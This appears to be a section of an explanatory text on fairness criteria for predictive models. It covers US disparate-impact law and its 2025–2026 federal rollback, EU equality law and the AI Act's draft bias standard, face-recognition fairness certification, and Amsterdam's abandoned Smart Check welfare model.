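In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but hits one group harder than another. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the part that covers employment. A claim has up to three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes a disparate impact.
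2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

Only the first step resembles independence. In the second, the employer needs evidence about outcomes, for instance that 80% of high scorers succeed and 5% of low scorers do. If the evidence is good and nobody identifies a better alternative, a ratio of 0.33 is lawful. Disparate-impact law therefore does not require equal selection rates, although an employer may aim for them to avoid the trouble and cost of defending a test.

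The 1978 guidelines contain a second definition, which most discussions of the four-fifths figure leave out. Under section 14B(8), a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference does not show up in job performance. This compares the gap in scores with the gap in outcomes, much as base-rate tracking does. The guidelines' criterion for deciding when to examine a test is therefore close to independence, while the criterion used in the examination is closer to calibration.

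### Federal policy since April 2025

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect in each area of law depends on whether the disparate-impact rule there comes from a statute.

**Federally funded programmes.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. Agencies' regulations added a ban on unintended discriminatory effects. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed that ban from its own Title VI regulations, which cover many police forces and courts. The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue to enforce such regulations, so once an agency drops its ban, nobody can bring a claim under it.

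**Lending.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing this test, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau now says the Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. NCLC, a US consumer law centre, replies that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

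The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car finance. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and some states, such as New Jersey, recognize such claims under their own laws.

**Employment.** The rule is in Title VII, a statute that only Congress can change and only a court can strike down. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), whose opinions guide federal agencies, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them, and it named the Uniform Guidelines in particular. Under the opinion, tests and background checks would be presumed to be related to the job. According to Mondaq, employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible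 job-relatedness". Employers would then meet the second step of a claim very easily, and a score as informative as the one in the training-course example would be safe however large its selection gap.

Former civil rights officials disputed the opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argued that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the Justice Department relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

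In July, the federal personnel agency, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. On December 8, the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on evaluating hiring and promotion, along with a requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their staff every year, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), an Associated Press report. The EEOC had projected in its published agenda that it would rescind the guidelines effective January 2027. According to the National Law Review, it also said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them.

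Members of the EEOC disagree about what a disparity shows. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, says the annual reports encourage people to assume any disparity results from discrimination, and push companies towards illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against ending the reports, says they help the agency see whether one worker's complaint is part of a pattern. She cited a waste company with about 50 employees that had only one woman on its staff over four years.

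Lucas is partly right, because an employer that uses a calibrated score and a single threshold will usually have unequal selection rates if base rates differ. But an employer that turns away qualified women will also have unequal selection rates. Distinguishing between the two requires more data about applicants and outcomes. The annual reports counted only employees, so they could be used at most to decide where to look.

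Workers can still sue under Title VII, so Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reports the same advice from other experts. Employers and auditors may well keep using the four-fifths figure out of habit after it disappears from the EEOC's rules.

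### Thresholds that depend on the group

Satisfying either independence or separation often requires a different threshold for each group. Under US law, treating someone differently because of race or sex is called disparate treatment, and it is unlawful in many cases where a gap in results alone would not be.

Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore could not apply the 80/20 rule or the 40% rule to hiring scores if the two groups were races or sexes, since both rules give people with the same score different odds of a job.

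*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how the two kinds of liability can conflict. The city of New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion, found that white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

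Changing a finished score by group is much riskier legally than correcting a model before it scores anyone. Developers can choose a better label, add informative features or look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, and everyone then faces the same rule. But even these early changes have become less certain legally under the current EEOC. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas says a decision is unlawful if demographic data motivate it "in whole or in part". The agency has also withdrawn 1979 guidelines that described when employers could voluntarily take race or sex into account to correct an imbalance. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense.

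Lenders are in a similar position. According to the law firm Steptoe, the new Regulation B still bans disparate treatment and also bars or restricts credit programmes that target people by race, sex or religion.

These limits weaken one proposal for resolving the conflict between criteria. Holden-Sim and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that minimizes expected court damages, weighting each criterion by the chance that the court prefers it. They tested this with assumed costs on a model trained on the COMPAS data and got thresholds of 0.54 and 0.41 for the two racial groups, slightly favouring Black defendants. The gap in selection rates fell from 23.6 percentage points to 2.9 and the gap in false positive rates from 16.2 to 3.3, while the gap in positive predictive value grew from 6.2 to 15.4. But the method assumes that only a misclassified person would sue. In US hiring or lending,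 people could also sue over the use of separate thresholds.

Calibration can also create legal problems, because a score sometimes has to use group membership to be calibrated within each group. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a COMPAS score that took sex into account, because men and women reoffend at different rates and ignoring sex would make the score less accurate. Section 703(l) of Title VII would bar an employer from adding points for sex to make a hiring test more accurate. Whether a score may use a group difference depends on the law of each field, even when using it would improve accuracy.

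### Equality law in the EU

EU directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in roughly the way US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. As in the US, courts that find a gap between groups then consider whether the practice is justified.

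The directives contain no four-fifths figure. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British rule protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition met by 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women. The EU's Court of Justice said the percentage of women did not appear to be considerably smaller, but added that a smaller gap could indicate discrimination if it persisted for a long time. The ratio of the two figures is 0.89, which would also pass the US four-fifths guideline.

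*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes 2025 rulings by the Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling, arguing that its system finds the people most likely to be interested. The disagreement is again between equal selection and accurate prediction, in this case prediction of who will be interested in an advertisement.

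Group-specific rules are risky in the EU too, though the directives allow "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. The Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men in jobs where women are underrepresented, provided someone considers each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex even over a better-qualified one. A lower hiring threshold for one sex looks much like the Swedish rule.

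The EU is stricter than Wisconsin about using sex to make predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. If men and women with the same driving record have different accident rates, an insurer that ignores sex may be unable to set premiums that are calibrated for both.

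### The AI Act and its draft standard

The EU's AI Act classifies systems used in areas such as employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article does not specify which rates to compare or how large a difference is acceptable.

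These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The details are supposed to come from technical standards. A company can comply in some other way, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, following it creates a presumption that the company meets the matching requirement. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, which opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano reports that the draft accepts that a system cannot optimize every metric at once. It leaves the choice to the provider, who must:

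- identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights;
- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
- fix the tolerated error before testing;
- record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation.

Fixing the tolerance first stops a provider from running every test and reporting the best result, but the provider can still choose a metric it expects to pass. A provider who picks sufficiency, for example, will often have little to correct, because ordinary training tends to come close to satisfying it. How much the draft constrains providers therefore depends on whether a weak justification has consequences.

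The draft also requires evidence that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming it is until someone finds a problem. This evidence is hard to get for small groups. Suppose a test set has 100 people from each of two groups who should be rejected, and the system wrongly accepts 20 in each. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points, so the provider has not shown that the true gap is below 5 points. Showing that would take about 490 such people from each group.

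Napolitano's main criticism is that few outsiders will see any of this. The provider shares the bias profile only with the authorities, and people whom a system rejects have no right to know in advance which objective the provider chose. Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit also assess their own compliance. The draft requires tests of the data and the output, but only recommends testing the real-world effects on people.

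### Certifying face recognition

Face recognition has a published standard for measuring differences between groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024. It calls for testers to report differences and ratios between groups in two error rates but does not prescribe a single measure of fairness, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of face verification. The false match rate is how often a system accepts two different people as the same person, and the false non-match rate is how often it fails to recognize the right person. A system would satisfy separation if both rates were equal across groups.

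The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure sign-in, runs a certification programme that compares only false reject rates across skin tones, ages and genders. The false reject rate is how often a system turns away a genuine user. This is one of the two error rates that separation requires to be equal across groups, so a system could pass even if impostors got past the check much more easily in one group than in another.

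Researchers have proposed many metrics that reduce the rates to one number, and these do not always agree. The testing company Fime and academic partners evaluated 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) concludes that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Another 2026 paper, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes an index of how inconsistent the metrics' results are for the same model.

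This can happen in an invented case where system A has false match rates of 0.001% and 0.01% in two groups, and a false non-match rate of 1% in both. System B has equal false match rates in the two groups, but false non-match rates of 1% and 3%. A is fairer if a certifier looks at the largest difference between the groups (0.009 percentage points against 2), but B is fairer if it looks at the largest ratio (3 against 10).

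Both metrics measure departures from separation, so a certifier who has chosen that criterion must still decide how to measure a violation. This disagreement does not arise from unequal base rates.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than most public bodies in trying to make a model fair, then abandoned the model, as MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025. The model, Smart Check, was meant to screen welfare applications and flag those that staff should investigate for errors or fraud. Its designers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

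A false positive here is someone the city investigates although nothing is wrong with their application. The city mainly wanted to keep wrongful investigations from falling more heavily on some groups than on others, so it focused on how often the model wrongly flagged people, which is close to requiring equal false positive rates. It could instead have compared what share of each group the model flagged, which is independence, or how often its flags were right, which is half of sufficiency.

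The first version failed this test because it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though its inputs did not include nationality. The team reweighted the training data so that past cases in which applicants with a non-Western background had made significant mistakes counted for less, and similar cases among applicants with a Western background counted for more. On the historical data, the two groups became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Unlike separate thresholds, reweighting uses group membership only in training, so the finished model applied the same rule to every applicant.

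In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications for about three months. The bias came back in a different form, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although the city had hoped to investigate fewer. It was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project.

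The impossibility theorem does not explain this failure, because equal false positive rates are achievable on their own even when base rates differ. The model came close to equal rates on old data but not on new applicants. Similarly, when Smola and Smola imposed equal error rates on COMPAS data, part of that equality was lost on the test set. The training data covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate, who may have differed from applicants in general. Correcting for nationality also did nothing to keep error rates similar for men and women.

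Poor performance alone would have been reason enough to stop, because a model that selects no better than caseworkers and sends more people to investigation is of little use even if its errors are evenly spread. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, had opposed the project before the pilot began. Its members objected to the city using any algorithm to look for suspects among welfare applicants, so no choice between error rates could have answered their objection.
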